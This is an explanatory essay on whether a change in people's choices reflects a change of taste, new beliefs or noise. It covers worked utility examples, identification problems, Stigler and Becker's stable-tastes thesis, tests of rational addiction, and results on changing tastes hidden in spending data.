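# Telling a change in preferences from learning about fixed preferences

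## One change in behaviour and three explanations of it

People's choices change over time, as when a diner who always ordered fish starts ordering chicken, or a smoker quits. Economists and philosophers usually explain a choice by the person's desires and beliefs together, so a new choice can come from a change in either. People also choose somewhat erratically, so their choices can change even when nothing about them has. Economists need to tell these explanations apart when they ask why demand for a product fell, as do AI researchers when they try to build systems that act on people's preferences. In both fields the observer often sees only the choices.

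### Ana stops ordering fish

Suppose that Ana eats at the same restaurant every week and prefers the fish to the chicken. The fish carries a small risk of contamination and the chicken carries none. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a higher number means that the person prefers the outcome. Ana's gives 10 to safe fish, −40 to contaminated fish and 6 to chicken. When she orders she does not know which sort of fish will arrive, so she multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. The sum is the expected utility of ordering fish. If she puts the probability of contamination at 0.04, it comes to

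0.96 × 10 + 0.04 × (−40) = 8,

which is more than 6, and she orders fish.

Then she reads about a polluted bay and raises her probability to 0.20. The expected utility of fish falls to 0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × (−40) = 0, and she orders chicken. (A rise to 0.08 would have made her indifferent.) She likes fish as much as she did before. This is *learning about the world*, a change of belief, whether or not the new belief is true, about what an option will bring.

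The same switch can happen while her belief stays at 0.04. Suppose she likes fish less than she used to, so that a safe plate of it is now worth about 1.67 to her. The expected utility is then 0.96 × 1.67 − 1.6, which is again about 0. Here her *taste* has changed, meaning how much she values an outcome apart from her beliefs about how to get it.

Or nothing has changed and she happened to order chicken that night. *Noise* is variation in choices or answers that reflects neither a change of taste nor a change of belief. A common way to model it is the logit rule, under which the better option is more likely but not certain. With fish worth 8 and chicken worth 6,

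P(fish) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(8 − 6)/2)) ≈ 0.73.

The divisor 2 sets how erratic Ana is. As it shrinks towards zero, she nearly always takes the better option, and as it grows, her choice approaches a coin toss. With the divisor at 2, she has a 0.27 chance of ordering chicken on a single occasion, with her tastes and beliefs unchanged. The rule belongs to a family of probabilistic choice models that the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s for data on many people, each observed making one choice. In such data, the randomness can also represent differences between people that the researcher does not see.

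One chicken dinner is therefore weak evidence of anything, but three in a row are better evidence. If nothing has changed and each week's noise is independent of the last, the probability of three chicken dinners in a row is about 0.02. If the expected utility of fish has dropped to 0, the probability of chicken is 0.95 on any one night and 0.86 on three in a row. Watching Ana's orders for longer will distinguish noise from a lasting change, but it will not show whether her beliefs or her preferences changed, because she would order fish one time in twenty whether she feared contamination or had stopped liking fish.

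### Certified fish

The two changes are *observationally equivalent* for this kind of data, meaning that they predict the same choices between the restaurant's fish and its chicken. They are the two ends of a range. Let p be the probability Ana assigns to contamination and u the value she puts on safe fish. The expected utility of fish is 0 for every pair that satisfies u = 40p/(1 − p). For example, a probability of 0.10 and a value of about 4.4 satisfy this equation, which would mean that Ana has become somewhat more worried about contamination and somewhat less fond of fish.

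Now the restaurant offers fish that a laboratory has certified as safe. For the Ana whose belief changed, certified fish is worth the full 10, and she goes back to it. For the Ana whose taste changed it is worth 1.7, and she stays with chicken. With the same amount of noise as before, the chances that she picks fish over chicken are:

| What happened to Ana | Ordinary fish | Certified fish |
|---|---|---|
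| Nothing | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Her belief changed | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| Her taste changed | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Both columns are needed, because a changed belief looks the same as a changed taste in Ana's choices about ordinary fish, and the same as no change at all in her choices about certified fish. Together, the columns show a different pattern for each explanation. They also settle the mixed cases, because we can work out u from how often Ana takes certified fish, and then p from u and her choices about ordinary fish.

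Econometricians use the term *identification* for cases where the data, together with stated assumptions, leave only one explanation or one value of a quantity. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of the term's many uses, Lewbel (2018) counts a quantity as identified if a researcher who knew everything that data of a given kind could ever reveal could work out its value. This requires different values of the quantity to imply different data. His textbook example is a puzzle about pig iron that Philip Wright took up in 1915. Prices and quantities seemed to trace an upward-sloping demand curve, as if buyers wanted more iron when it cost more. Wright pointed out that demand had been shifting and that the points lay along the supply curve. More observations of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake.

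Lewbel also insists that identification always requires a model, even in an experiment. An *identifying assumption* is one that makes identification possible but that the data do not establish. The fish test has several: Ana trusts the certificate, the certificate does not put her off by reminding her of contamination, she is about as erratic as she was before, and the value of contaminated fish is still −40. The last is the easiest to overlook. Suppose that her belief stays at 0.04 and her liking for safe fish at 10, but that she comes to dread food poisoning so much that contaminated fish now counts as −240. The expected utility of ordinary fish is then 9.6 − 9.6 = 0, and she switches to chicken. When she is offered certified fish, she goes back to fish. She behaves exactly like someone whose belief changed, although the change was in how much she minds an outcome.

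This weakness is general. Tsakas (2025) recalls in *Belief identification by proxy* that ordinary choice data identify a person's beliefs only if the researcher assumes that her utilities do not depend on the state of the world. Ana's do, since the same plate is worth 10 in one state and −40 in the other. His remedy is to add a proxy, a further uncertain fact in which the person has no stake once the original state is settled. The researcher identifies her beliefs about the proxy in each state and uses them to work out her beliefs about the state itself. *Bayesian Identification* uses the randomness in people's choices instead. It proves that a researcher can recover both beliefs and state-dependent utilities from choice frequencies under two information treatments, provided that one treatment is strictly more informative than the other. The certificate is a crude version of the same idea,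 since it changes what Ana knows without changing the food.

A more direct remedy is to ask her. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argues that economists who study decisions under uncertainty can learn little from choice data alone and should survey people about their own probabilities. He illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters have taken as a sign that they care about fairness. Manski works out the best offer for six types of proposer, who either care only about their own payoff or care equally about both players' payoffs, and who hold one of three beliefs about which offers responders will accept. Four of the six types offer exactly half. They include both a selfish and a fair-minded proposer who think the chance of acceptance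 rises from zero to certainty as the offer rises to half. An even split alone therefore does not show whether the proposer cares about fairness. Asking about the chance of acceptance would help in some cases, but not with these two, who would give the same answer. Ana's case is easier, because "about one in five" would suggest that her belief explains her behaviour, and "about one in twenty" would suggest another explanation. Asking her requires a new identifying assumption, that the probability she reports is the one she acts on.

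### Basic and derived preferences

Whether Ana's preferences changed depends on what "preferences" means. Manski notes that economists who apply expected utility use the word for rankings of outcomes, while decision theorists often use it for rankings of actions. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, distinguish "fundamental" preferences over fully specified outcomes from "derived" preferences over actions. Fundamental preferences correspond to tastes, and other philosophers call them basic. A *derived preference* is a ranking of options that results from tastes together with beliefs, so it can change while tastes stay fixed. If Ana read about the bay, her derived preference changed but her taste did not. Standard rational choice theory, as Dietrich and List describe it, allows only this kind of change.

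Whether a change in behaviour counts as a change in preferences depends on how the outcomes are described. Lang and van der Torre, in *From Belief Change to Preference Change*, discuss a diner who wants the sushi on a plate until he learns that the cook made it with old fish. Both before and after he found out, he preferred eating fresh sushi to not eating, and not eating to eating stale sushi. His preferences over outcomes stayed the same if the model describes outcomes by whether he eats and whether the fish is fresh, but they reversed if it records only whether he eats. Lang and van der Torre contrast this with a person who grows tired of a favourite brand of mustard, which they call a change of taste.

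A theorist can describe even the mustard case as learning by saying that the person ranks something mustard brings about, rather than mustard itself, and has found out that the old brand no longer brings it about. Stigler and Becker, in *De Gustibus*, are the best-known defenders of the view that economists can explain apparent changes of taste with stable preferences. Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, compares that view with looser ones. In his strictest model, every change of preference comes from new information. Another also allows prior beliefs to change, and the most general allows fundamental desires to change too.

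Dietrich and List accept that redescription works for some cases but doubt that it works for all. A person who learns by Bayes's rule, the formula for revising probabilities given evidence, must already have been aware of every outcome that she later takes seriously and given it some probability. Evidence also rules possibilities out for good, so people who switch back and forth between two preferences are hard to model as learners unless the list of outcomes grows enormously. And people who only learn have no reason to guard against their own future preferences, whereas a man fighting an addiction to alcohol may stay out of a bar because he predicts that the wine will tempt him once he is inside. Their general complaint is that the theorist can keep tastes fixed only by attributing to people beliefs and preferences over an implausibly fine-grained set of outcomes. An earlier paper of theirs,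 *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (2011), gives the example of a businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity. He may have learned something from the crash, but Dietrich and List find it unsatisfactory to say that only information changed him.

Dietrich and List themselves propose that people rank things by the properties that matter to them at the time. Suppose someone gives health more weight than sweetness. When both properties matter to her, she prefers a plain healthy cake to a sweet unhealthy one. When only sweetness matters, she prefers the sweet one. She has learned nothing new about either cake, and the relative weight of the two properties hasn't changed. If taste is defined as value apart from belief, her taste in cakes has changed. But Dietrich and List show that the same mathematics also fits a reading in which her preferences over cakes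 *as she perceives them* are stable and only her perception changes with the context. They write that the choice between the readings is, to some extent, "in the eye of the beholder", and that psychology may have to settle it. So the boundary between basic and derived preferences is in dispute, and part of the dispute is about how to describe a mind. Ana's case is clear because the example fixes the list of outcomes in advance.

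### Learning what one likes

*Learning about one's own tastes* is also a change of belief, in this case about how much one will like an outcome, while the liking itself stays fixed. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) distinguishes it from learning about objective circumstances. The paper gives the example of one of its authors, who had assumed that she would not like celeriac, tried it late and found that she did.

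Delaney and colleagues' experiment shows how such learning appears in people's choices. They gave each of 646 online participants fixed values, between 50 and 80 points, for several fictional fruits, but at first told them only guesses that could be off by as much as 25 points or, for some, 49. Participants learned a fruit's true value by "eating" a unit of it, and the points they collected became money. They reversed earlier choices, mostly in the first rounds, even though their tastes could not have changed. They picked the best bundle according to their own information only 61.0% of the time, and Delaney and colleagues attribute the other choices partly to exploration and partly to error. Choices settled down later, but some participants had stopped trying new fruits while still underrating them. These low guesses could last for the whole game, whereas participants corrected high ones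 when they tried the fruit. Stable choices are therefore poor evidence that people know what they like. Because the values were artificial, the experiment cannot show how common this is with real food.

Even with the certificate, Ana's refusal to eat the fish doesn't show that her taste has changed. Suppose she had eaten fish only a few times, always under a heavy sauce, and had overestimated how much she would like it plain. After a few plain dinners, she expects a value of 1.7 instead of 10, so she refuses certified fish just as she would if her taste had changed.

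### Why the label matters

Someone who wants to help Ana needs to know which of these things happened. If the newspaper story misled her and the true probability of contamination is 0.04, fish is still worth 8 to her given her tastes, and each chicken dinner leaves her 2 worse off than fish would. Telling her the true probability helps her by bringing her back to fish. If her taste changed instead, the same information doesn't help, because she already believes it and is right to order chicken. If the story was accurate and the risk is 0.20, she has no false belief to correct, but certified fish would give her 10, compared with 6 from chicken.

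The distinction is easy to miss in models that combine the causes. For example, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) groups preferences, beliefs and emotions together in a person's "cognitive state". Knowing only that Ana's cognitive state had changed would not tell us whether information could help her.

How much this matters depends on what the helper intends to do. Informing Ana is safe under either explanation, because it helps her if she was misled and does her no harm if she was not. But a host who overrules her stated wish and serves her ordinary fish leaves her better off by 2 if a false belief caused the switch, and worse off by 6 if her taste had changed. Overruling her helps on average only if the probability that she was misled is above three quarters. However many times he has seen her order chicken, those orders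 don't favour that explanation over the other.

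## Stigler and Becker's claim that tastes do not change

An economist could avoid asking whether Ana's taste changed by assuming that tastes never do. Stigler and Becker (1977) recommended this approach in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"). They took the saying to mean that nobody argues about tastes for the same reason that nobody argues about the Rocky Mountains, which will be there next year and are the same for everyone. People usually take it to mean that an argument has to stop once it comes down to a difference in taste. In Stigler and Becker's view, an economist who sees behaviour change should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, including prices that no shop displays.

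### How listening to music leads to more listening

The theory separates what people buy from what they value. Households buy market goods, such as concert tickets, and combine them with time and skill to produce what Stigler and Becker call commodities, such as music appreciation. Only commodities enter the utility function:

U = U(Z₁, ..., Zₘ), with Zᵢ = fᵢ(market goods, time, skill, other inputs).

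Each production function fᵢ gives the amount of commodity i that the inputs yield. The *shadow price* of music appreciation, which has no market price, is the money and time the household needs to produce one more unit. Tastes are the function U, which stays fixed in the theory while skills and shadow prices change.

The economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker explain the same pattern with a fixed taste. In year j, appreciation M depends on listening time t and on skill S, and skill depends on past appreciation and on education E:

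Mⱼ = M(tⱼ, Sⱼ), Sⱼ = h(Mⱼ₋₁, Mⱼ₋₂, ..., Eⱼ).

Listening to music this year raises the listener's skill next year. An hour of listening then produces more appreciation, so the shadow price of appreciation falls and the listener consumes more of it. Stigler and Becker call the accumulated skill *consumption capital*.

Suppose a listener has ten free hours a week and spends t of them on music. An hour of music gives her S units of appreciation, M, and an hour of anything else gives her one unit of other enjoyment, Z. Her utility is √M + √Z. If she thinks only of the present week, she maximises √(S·t) + √(10 − t) by choosing t = 10S/(1 + S). As a beginner with S = 0.25, she listens for 2 hours and gets 0.5 units of appreciation. If those hours train her ear until S reaches 1, she then listens for 5 hours and gets 5 units. A unit of appreciation now takes her one hour instead of four, but her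 utility function has not changed.

A listener who looks ahead will also value the skill she is building. Stigler and Becker subtract that value from the shadow price, which becomes w/MPⱼ − Aⱼ. Here w is the value of an hour, MPⱼ is the extra appreciation from one more hour, and Aⱼ is the value of the time that today's practice will save later. Aⱼ approaches zero as the listener nears the end of her life, so young people have the most reason to practise.

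None of the three explanations of Ana's switch to chicken quite fits this listener. She values appreciation as much as ever, and her choice isn't noise. Her beliefs may have changed, but only because the amount of appreciation she gets from an hour of music has really changed.

### Heroin, advertising and fashion

Stigler and Becker treat heroin as the reverse case. The commodity is euphoria, and its shadow price rises with use because using heroin today reduces how much euphoria it gives tomorrow. Consumption of euphoria falls, but consumption of heroin can still grow if demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning that the quantity falls proportionally less than the price rises. Suppose a user with a budget of 10 has the utility function −1/M − 1/Z, where M is now euphoria. When a unit of heroin yields one unit of euphoria, he buys 5 units of heroin. When it yields only a quarter of a unit,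 he buys 6.7 and gets 1.7 units of euphoria. On this account, inelastic demand causes the growing use, whereas the usual view is that addiction causes inelastic demand. Stigler and Becker infer that taxes on harmfully addictive goods mostly take money from addicts, whereas taxes on beneficially addictive ones mostly reduce consumption.

Advertising was a harder case, because John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that its central function is to create desires. Stigler and Becker write the commodity as Z = g(A)·x, where x is the amount of the product and g(A) is what the consumer thinks each unit contributes, given the advertising A. The commodity's shadow price is the product's price divided by g(A). If a campaign for a $6 bottle of scent raises g from 2 to 3, the price of a unit of prestige falls from $3 to $2. The consumer's knowledge may be "real or fancied", so the campaign has changed a belief,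 as when Ana read about the bay. Unlike the usual theory, the model also implies that a firm gains more from advertising when demand for the commodity is more elastic, so even firms in highly competitive markets have a reason to advertise.

In the case of fashion, the commodity is social distinction, the sum of what a person gets from her surroundings and what she adds by her own efforts. When her neighbours buy the new style, she gets less distinction from her surroundings, so she buys the style too to catch up. Stigler and Becker predict that people in rich countries will give more attention to fashion than people in poor ones, even if their tastes are identical. They again use skill to explain attachment to custom. Old people change their ways less than young people when conditions change, because they have more skills suited to the old conditions and fewer years in which to benefit from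 new skills.

### A rule of method or a fact about people

Some of Stigler and Becker's sentences are plainly about people. They write that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", and they call their thesis an assertion about the world that cannot be proved directly. But they set out to show that economists may *usefully* treat tastes as stable, and they say economists should choose between their view and the usual one according to which yields more useful results. In their conclusion they even call the hypothesis trivial, since it is merely an instruction to apply standard economic logic as widely as possible.

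Stigler and Becker's arguments support their methodological rule much better than their factual claim that tastes do not change. If a fixed utility function accounts for rising heroin use, an economist can explain the rise without assuming that tastes changed, but the addict's tastes may still have changed.

The main argument for the rule is that a change in tastes can explain any behaviour, because an economist can always say afterwards that people had come to want what they chose. An explanation by prices is more constrained. Demand curves slope downwards, so if the shadow price of appreciation falls, people must consume more of it, other things being equal. Stigler and Becker call assumptions of unstable tastes a "convenient crutch" for an analysis that has bogged down.

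Cowen (2001), in *How Do Economists Think About Rationality?*, reports that most economists reject Stigler and Becker's extreme version of the claim but share their suspicion of explanations that rely on changing preferences. He thinks this suspicion is misplaced. Researchers often have data on preferences themselves, which they can use to test a claim that preferences changed. Some events are also hard to explain by preferences. When wages rise, for example, many firms replace workers with machines, and the higher cost of labour explains this far more easily than a new preference for machines. Cowen also names behaviour that seems to require changing preferences, such as the Christmas boom in spending and the fact that young men take the most risks, although they have the most years to lose, and take fewer as they age.

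Cowen's reply works where someone has measured preferences separately from the behaviour to be explained. Without such data, the original complaint stands.

### Unobserved skill can explain anything too

The same complaint applies to consumption capital when nobody has measured it. Suppose an observer sees only that the music listener went from 2 hours a week to 5. Her skill may have risen from 0.25 to 1. Or her skill may have stayed at 0.25 while the weight she puts on music doubled, so that her utility is now 2√M + √Z. Both explanations give exactly 5 hours, because only the weight multiplied by the square root of skill affects her choice. Stigler and Becker concede that they have partly translated unstable tastes into variables in the production function. (Donaldson and Selden have a formal proof that spending can hide a change of taste.)

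Pollak (2002), in *Gary Becker's Contributions to Family and Household Economics*, calls the choice between unobserved tastes and unobserved household technology "mere semantics" when the aim is to predict behaviour. He adds that the choice can matter when judging whether a policy made people better off. Suppose that free concerts caused the listener's change. If they raised her skill, they helped her, because her utility rose from 3.54 to 4.47. If they changed her taste, the answer depends on which utility function is used. Under her old one, 5 hours of music is worse than 2 (3.35 against 3.54), but under her new one it is better (4.47 against 4.24).

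Measuring the capital would settle the matter, but Pollak doubts that the theory's commodities can always be measured. Researchers can count hours of listening, but "music appreciation" seems to him more like a utility than the output of a production process. If it is a utility, calling a change in it a change in skill confuses tastes with technology.

Pollak's other objection, which he first made with Wachter, is that shadow prices can depend on tastes. People care how they spend their time as well as what they get from it. Someone who likes cooking gets both a meal and an enjoyable hour from it. Two people with the same skills and equipment but different tastes for cooking and cleaning will choose different amounts of each, and these choices will give them different shadow prices. An economist who explained their behaviour by the difference in prices would be explaining it by tastes without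 noticing. This seems a serious difficulty for music, since many people listen because they enjoy the time spent listening.

The philosopher Richard Bradley questions the assumption that tastes are fixed. The strictest of his three models, which allows only for new information, fits the advertising example better than the music example, because a trained ear is more than a piece of information. In *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley (2007) treats a change of preference as a judgement by which people make up their minds, and rejects the view that it follows mechanically from intrinsic desires and information. On his account, someone can decide that music matters more to her without gaining a skill or learning a fact. But this account gives up the restriction that Stigler and Becker valued, so a researcher who uses it needs other evidence of when such a judgement took place.

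### Rational addiction and the demand for milk

Consumption capital is easier to test when a model says how it grows and how people plan for it. Becker and Kevin Murphy published such a model, the theory of *rational addiction*, in 1988. Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the milk addiction paradox*, set it out in yearly steps. Past consumption builds up a stock, and a larger stock raises the value of consuming a little more now. Consumers know this and plan for it. In the simplest version the stock is just last year's consumption, and the best plan satisfies

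c(t) = a + b₁·c(t − 1) + b₂·c(t + 1) − d·p(t),

where c is consumption and p is price. Last year's smoking matters because it makes smoking more attractive now. Next year's smoking matters because smoking now will make smoking more attractive then, which is worth more to someone who expects to smoke a lot. A smoker who learns that cigarettes will cost more next year may therefore cut down today. Both effects come from the same feature of the utility function, except that consumers discount the later one, so b₂ should equal b₁ times the discount factor, the weight they give next year relative to this one.

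Economists took a positive b₂ as the sign that people look ahead, since someone who follows habit without planning responds only to the past and present. The test does not show whether tastes are fixed. The utility function over cigarettes and the stock stays the same throughout, but the value of a given cigarette changes with the stock. A theorist can call this a stable taste for cigarettes given a history of smoking, or a changing taste for cigarettes. Pollak sees changing tastes in the 1988 model and reports that Becker no longer regarded stable preferences as a foundation of his approach.

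Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the standard test for rational addiction to Canadian data on total consumption. Milk, eggs and oranges all appeared to be addictive, and milk was estimated to be more addictive than cigarettes.

They used simulations to trace the result to the test itself. They generated consumption data that depended only on the current price and on random influences that persisted from year to year, with no addiction, and then ran the test. It often indicated addiction, especially when consumption in neighbouring years was highly correlated. To see why, suppose that the price of milk is constant and that each year's departure from average consumption is 0.9 times the previous year's plus a random shock. An ordinary regression of consumption on the years before and after gives both a coefficient of 0.9/(1 + 0.9²), or about 0.50. Milk drinkers then seem to be addicted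 and to care as much about next year as about this one, although the coefficients only reflect the correlation between neighbouring years. If the persistent influence were a slow change in the public's taste for milk, the test would make it look like planning with a fixed utility function.

Researchers usually try to avoid this error by using prices or taxes from other years as *instruments*, which stand in for past and future consumption. In Auld and Grootendorst's simulations, the estimates were often unstable and depended heavily on the choice of instruments. False findings were also likely when even a small part of the variation in prices was a response to demand. They concluded that researchers using data of this kind will often be unable to distinguish rational addiction from mere persistence.

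Dragone and Raggi attribute the problem to the equation rather than the theory. Infinitely many consumption paths satisfy the equation, and all but one eventually explode. They estimate the remaining path, in which present consumption depends on past consumption and on present and future prices, but not on future consumption. A slow drift in demand makes consumption similar in neighbouring years, but it gives people no reason to respond this year to next year's price. With the same Canadian data, milk, eggs and oranges no longer appeared addictive, but cigarettes still did.

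Their test needs its own identifying assumption, that future prices are related to present consumption only because people anticipate them. A response in either direction also counts as evidence of looking ahead, including a rise in purchases before a price increase. A household that stocks up on coffee before an announced tax could look rationally addicted to it if its purchases also persisted from year to year.

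## Donaldson and Selden's proof that spending can hide a change of taste

In the music example, a change of taste looked the same as an unmeasured change in skill. A change of taste can also look like no change at all. *A Note on the Recoverability and Uniqueness of Changing Tastes* (Donaldson and Selden, 1981) describes a person whose tastes change partway through her life, but who spends exactly as someone with fixed tastes would, whatever the prices and however much money she has.

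### Nina's plan and Nina's spending

Suppose that Nina has 100 to spend over three periods, and let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be her consumption in each. In period one her utility function is

U₁ = c₁^0.4 · c₂^0.4 · c₃^0.2.

This is a Cobb–Douglas function, so a person does best by spending a share of her money on each period equal to that period's exponent. A 1% rise in c₁ raises utility by about 0.4%, and a 1% rise in c₃ raises it by about 0.2%, so she gains by moving money to any period whose share is below its exponent. If all prices are 1, Nina plans to consume 40, 40 and 20.

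She consumes 40 in period one and has 60 left. Then her tastes change, and in period two her utility function is

U₂ = c₂^0.25 · c₃^0.75.

She now wants to spend a quarter of the remaining money in period two and the rest in period three. She actually consumes 40, 15 and 45 over the three periods.

Donaldson and Selden say that tastes have changed if U₂ ranks the remaining options differently from U₁. Nina's tastes have changed, because in period one she preferred 40 followed by 20 over 15 followed by 45, and in period two she prefers 15 followed by 45.

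Fay also has 100, but her utility function is always c₁^0.4 · c₂^0.15 · c₃^0.45. She plans to consume 40, 15 and 45, and does. She and Nina would also spend the same amounts as each other at any other prices and wealth, as long as both faced the same prices and had the same wealth. This is because Nina always spends 40% of her wealth in period one, a quarter of the remaining 60% (15% of her wealth) in period two, and the other 45% in period three. If both women had 200 and the price of period-two consumption were 2, both would spend 80, 30 and 90. We therefore cannot tell from spending data alone whether tastes changed.

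The reason is that Nina never acts on the taste she loses. In period two she and Fay rank the remaining options identically, because the ratio of 0.15 to 0.45 equals the ratio of 0.25 to 0.75. They disagree only in period one, about how to divide money between the two later periods, and at that point Nina only sets aside a total of 60 for them. The exponents 0.4 and 0.2 affect her spending only through their sum, so she would have spent the same if they had been 0.3 and 0.3, or 0.1 and 0.5.

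### Naive and sophisticated choice

Nina did not foresee the change. In the 1950s the economist Robert Strotz asked about a person who makes a plan and is free to reconsider it: "will he abide by it or disobey it?" Later economists distinguished two ways of choosing when the person will disobey the plan. Under *naive choice*, a person does whatever is best by her present tastes in each period and plans as if those tastes will last. Under *sophisticated choice*, she picks the best plan among those she will actually carry out.

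Suppose that Sofia has the same tastes as Nina in both periods but knows about the change in advance. She works backwards. Whatever amount R she leaves for later, she will spend R/4 in period two and 3R/4 in period three. In period one she therefore maximises

c₁^0.4 · (R/4)^0.4 · (3R/4)^0.2 = 0.54 · c₁^0.4 · R^0.6, where R = 100 − c₁.

The best choice is c₁ = 40, as it was for Nina. If Sofia could count on spending the remainder according to her present tastes, the constant would be 0.68 instead of 0.54. Knowing about the change makes any given amount of saving worth about a fifth less to her. This gives her a reason to save less, because saving does less good, and a reason to save more, to make up for the loss. With Cobb–Douglas utility, the two reasons cancel exactly. Pollak noticed in 1968 that naive and sophisticated choice can agree like this. Donaldson and Selden added that a person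 with fixed tastes can also spend the same amount.

### How far the result reaches

Donaldson and Selden's general theorem covers any number of periods and any finite sequence of changing utility functions that meet certain conditions. Each function must be continuous, smooth and increasing, with strictly convex indifference curves, and the value of a little more consumption must become infinite as consumption approaches zero. Each must also be *homothetic*, meaning that a person with twice the wealth would consume twice as much in every period at the same prices. Under every function except the last, the person must divide wealth between periods in shares that do not depend on prices or wealth. If these conditions hold, some fixed utility function generates the person's spending if she is naive, and some fixed utility function generates it if she is sophisticated. Naive and sophisticated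 spending may differ.

The proof treats a person in different periods as different people who share a budget. John Chipman showed in 1974 that if several people have homothetic preferences and always receive the same shares of total income, their combined spending is the same as that of a single person with one utility function. Nina's period-one self always controls 40% of the wealth and her period-two self the other 60%, so Chipman's result applies.

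The condition on shares is restrictive. Donaldson and Selden concede that, for practical purposes, every utility function except the last must be Cobb–Douglas. In *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, Selden and Wei (2015) found two wider families of utility functions, neither of which requires homothetic preferences. In one, a person whose utility is f(c₁) + g(c₂) + c₃ in period one and h(c₂) + c₃ in period two spends the same as a person with the fixed utility function f(c₁) + h(c₂) + c₃. As with Nina and Fay, the fixed function combines the old taste for period-one consumption with the new taste for everything later.

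Outside these families, spending can reveal the change. An example of a hidden change is a person with present bias, who always gives the current period extra weight. In period one she weights the three periods 1, ½ and ½, and in period two she weights the remaining periods 1 and ½. If her utility in each period is the logarithm of consumption, she plans to consume 50, 25 and 25 but actually consumes 50, 33.3 and 16.7. Her spending doesn't reveal her present bias, because the fixed weights 1, ⅔ and ⅓ would produce the same spending at all prices.

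If her utility is instead the square root of consumption, she consumes 66.7 in period one if naive and 69.0 if sophisticated. Selden and Wei show that no fixed utility function then fits her choices. Suppose she is naive and all prices are 1. She consumes four times as much in period two as in period three. If her tastes were fixed, a condition they derive would require a small rise in the period-two price to affect her period-one consumption four times as much as an equal rise in the period-three price, but the two effects are equal.

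Square roots are closer to the general case than logarithms are. *On Integrability and Changing Tastes* (Kannai, Selden and Wei, 2015) reports that the standard conditions for a single utility function to explain a person's spending generally fail when her tastes change. Donaldson and Selden's theorem therefore doesn't show that spending always hides a change of taste.

But a test of this kind requires the researcher to see how the same person, with the same history of tastes, would have spent at other prices. Someone who lives through the three periods once provides a single observation, and Cobb–Douglas exponents that match her spending shares will always fit it. Selden and Wei therefore propose laboratory experiments in which people choose under several sets of prices. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023) derives testable predictions for a general model from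 choices along several paths, but finds this very hard to do with a single path. With the data that economists usually have, then, spending can hide a change of taste in many cases that the theorem does not cover.

### Evidence of the abandoned plan

In period one, Nina, Sofia and Fay want different things for the later periods, so the researcher needs data on those wants. The researcher could ask them, or could look at the bonds they buy, as Selden and Wei suggest for detecting naive choice. Nina buys bonds that will pay 40 in period two and 20 in period three, and when period two comes she reinvests 25 of the 40. Fay buys bonds that will pay 15 and 45 and makes no changes later. Looking at bonds works only if people buy ones that match their plans, as they would if trading cost a little. If trading were free, Fay might buy any mixture and rearrange it later.

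The researcher cannot tell Fay from Sofia using bonds, because Sofia, who knows what she will want, also buys 15 and 45. To separate them, the researcher can offer in period one to lock in consumption of 40 and 20 for the later periods.

| | Consumption | Bonds bought in period one | Response to the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina (tastes change, naive) | 40, 15, 45 | 40 and 20 | Accepts if it is free, but will not pay |
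| Sofia (tastes change, sophisticated) | 40, 15, 45 | 15 and 45 | Pays up to about 20 of her 100 |
| Fay (tastes fixed) | 40, 15, 45 | 15 and 45 | Refuses even if it is free |

Such an offer is one example of a choice about which options to have later. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, give conditions on choices of this kind that identify a person who plans as Sofia does. Mihm and Ozbek (2015), in *Dynamic Choice and Consistent Planning*, use such choices to recover how a person expects to rank her options in the future. If Sofia would rather have only "40 then 20" available than have both that and "15 then 45", she must prefer "40 then 20" now and expect to choose "15 then 45" later. The researcher can then measure how naive she was by comparing the ranking she expected with her actual ranking in period two.

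This inference fails when she is indifferent between the options today. By her period-one tastes, Sofia is indifferent between 40 then 20 and 20 then 80, so she has no reason to restrict her options, although she will strongly prefer 20 then 80 in period two. Mihm and Ozbek (2019), in *On the identification of changing tastes*, deal with identification problems in the earlier literature by assuming that rankings are *monotone* with respect to a dominance relation. For Sofia, this could mean that she always prefers more consumption in one period if she gets no less in the other, however else her tastes change.

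This helps when we replace 40 then 20 with 41 then 20. Sofia now prefers 41 then 20 to 20 then 80, and she would give up access to 20 then 80 to make sure she gets it. She must therefore expect to rank 20 then 80 above 41 then 20 later. We assume that 41 then 20 is better than 40 then 20, so she must also expect to rank 20 then 80 above 40 then 20. The assumption is mild for money but less so for food, because a person who starts a diet may come to prefer the smaller helping.

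The method recovers the change that a person anticipates, so applying it to Nina's period-one choices would reveal no change. Most people seem to fall between Nina and Sofia. Studies typically find that people are partly aware of how their future choices will differ from what they now want.

### When new information explains the change of plan

Suppose Nina wrote down a plan to consume 40 in period two but consumed only 15. Her tastes may have changed, or she may have learned that she will have a large medical bill in period three. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, ask when a revised plan can rule out new information as the explanation.

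They suppose that a researcher knows how a person ranks a finite set of options in advance, and how often she holds each possible ranking later, when she has more information. The researcher tests whether she is *time-consistent*. This means that she has a utility u(x, ω) for each option x in each state ω, learns the state between the two dates, and ranks options in advance by their average utility across states, using the correct probabilities. The state can be a fact about the world, such as the bill, or her own hunger. A time-consistent person's tastes may therefore vary from day to day, provided that she allowed for this correctly when she planned.

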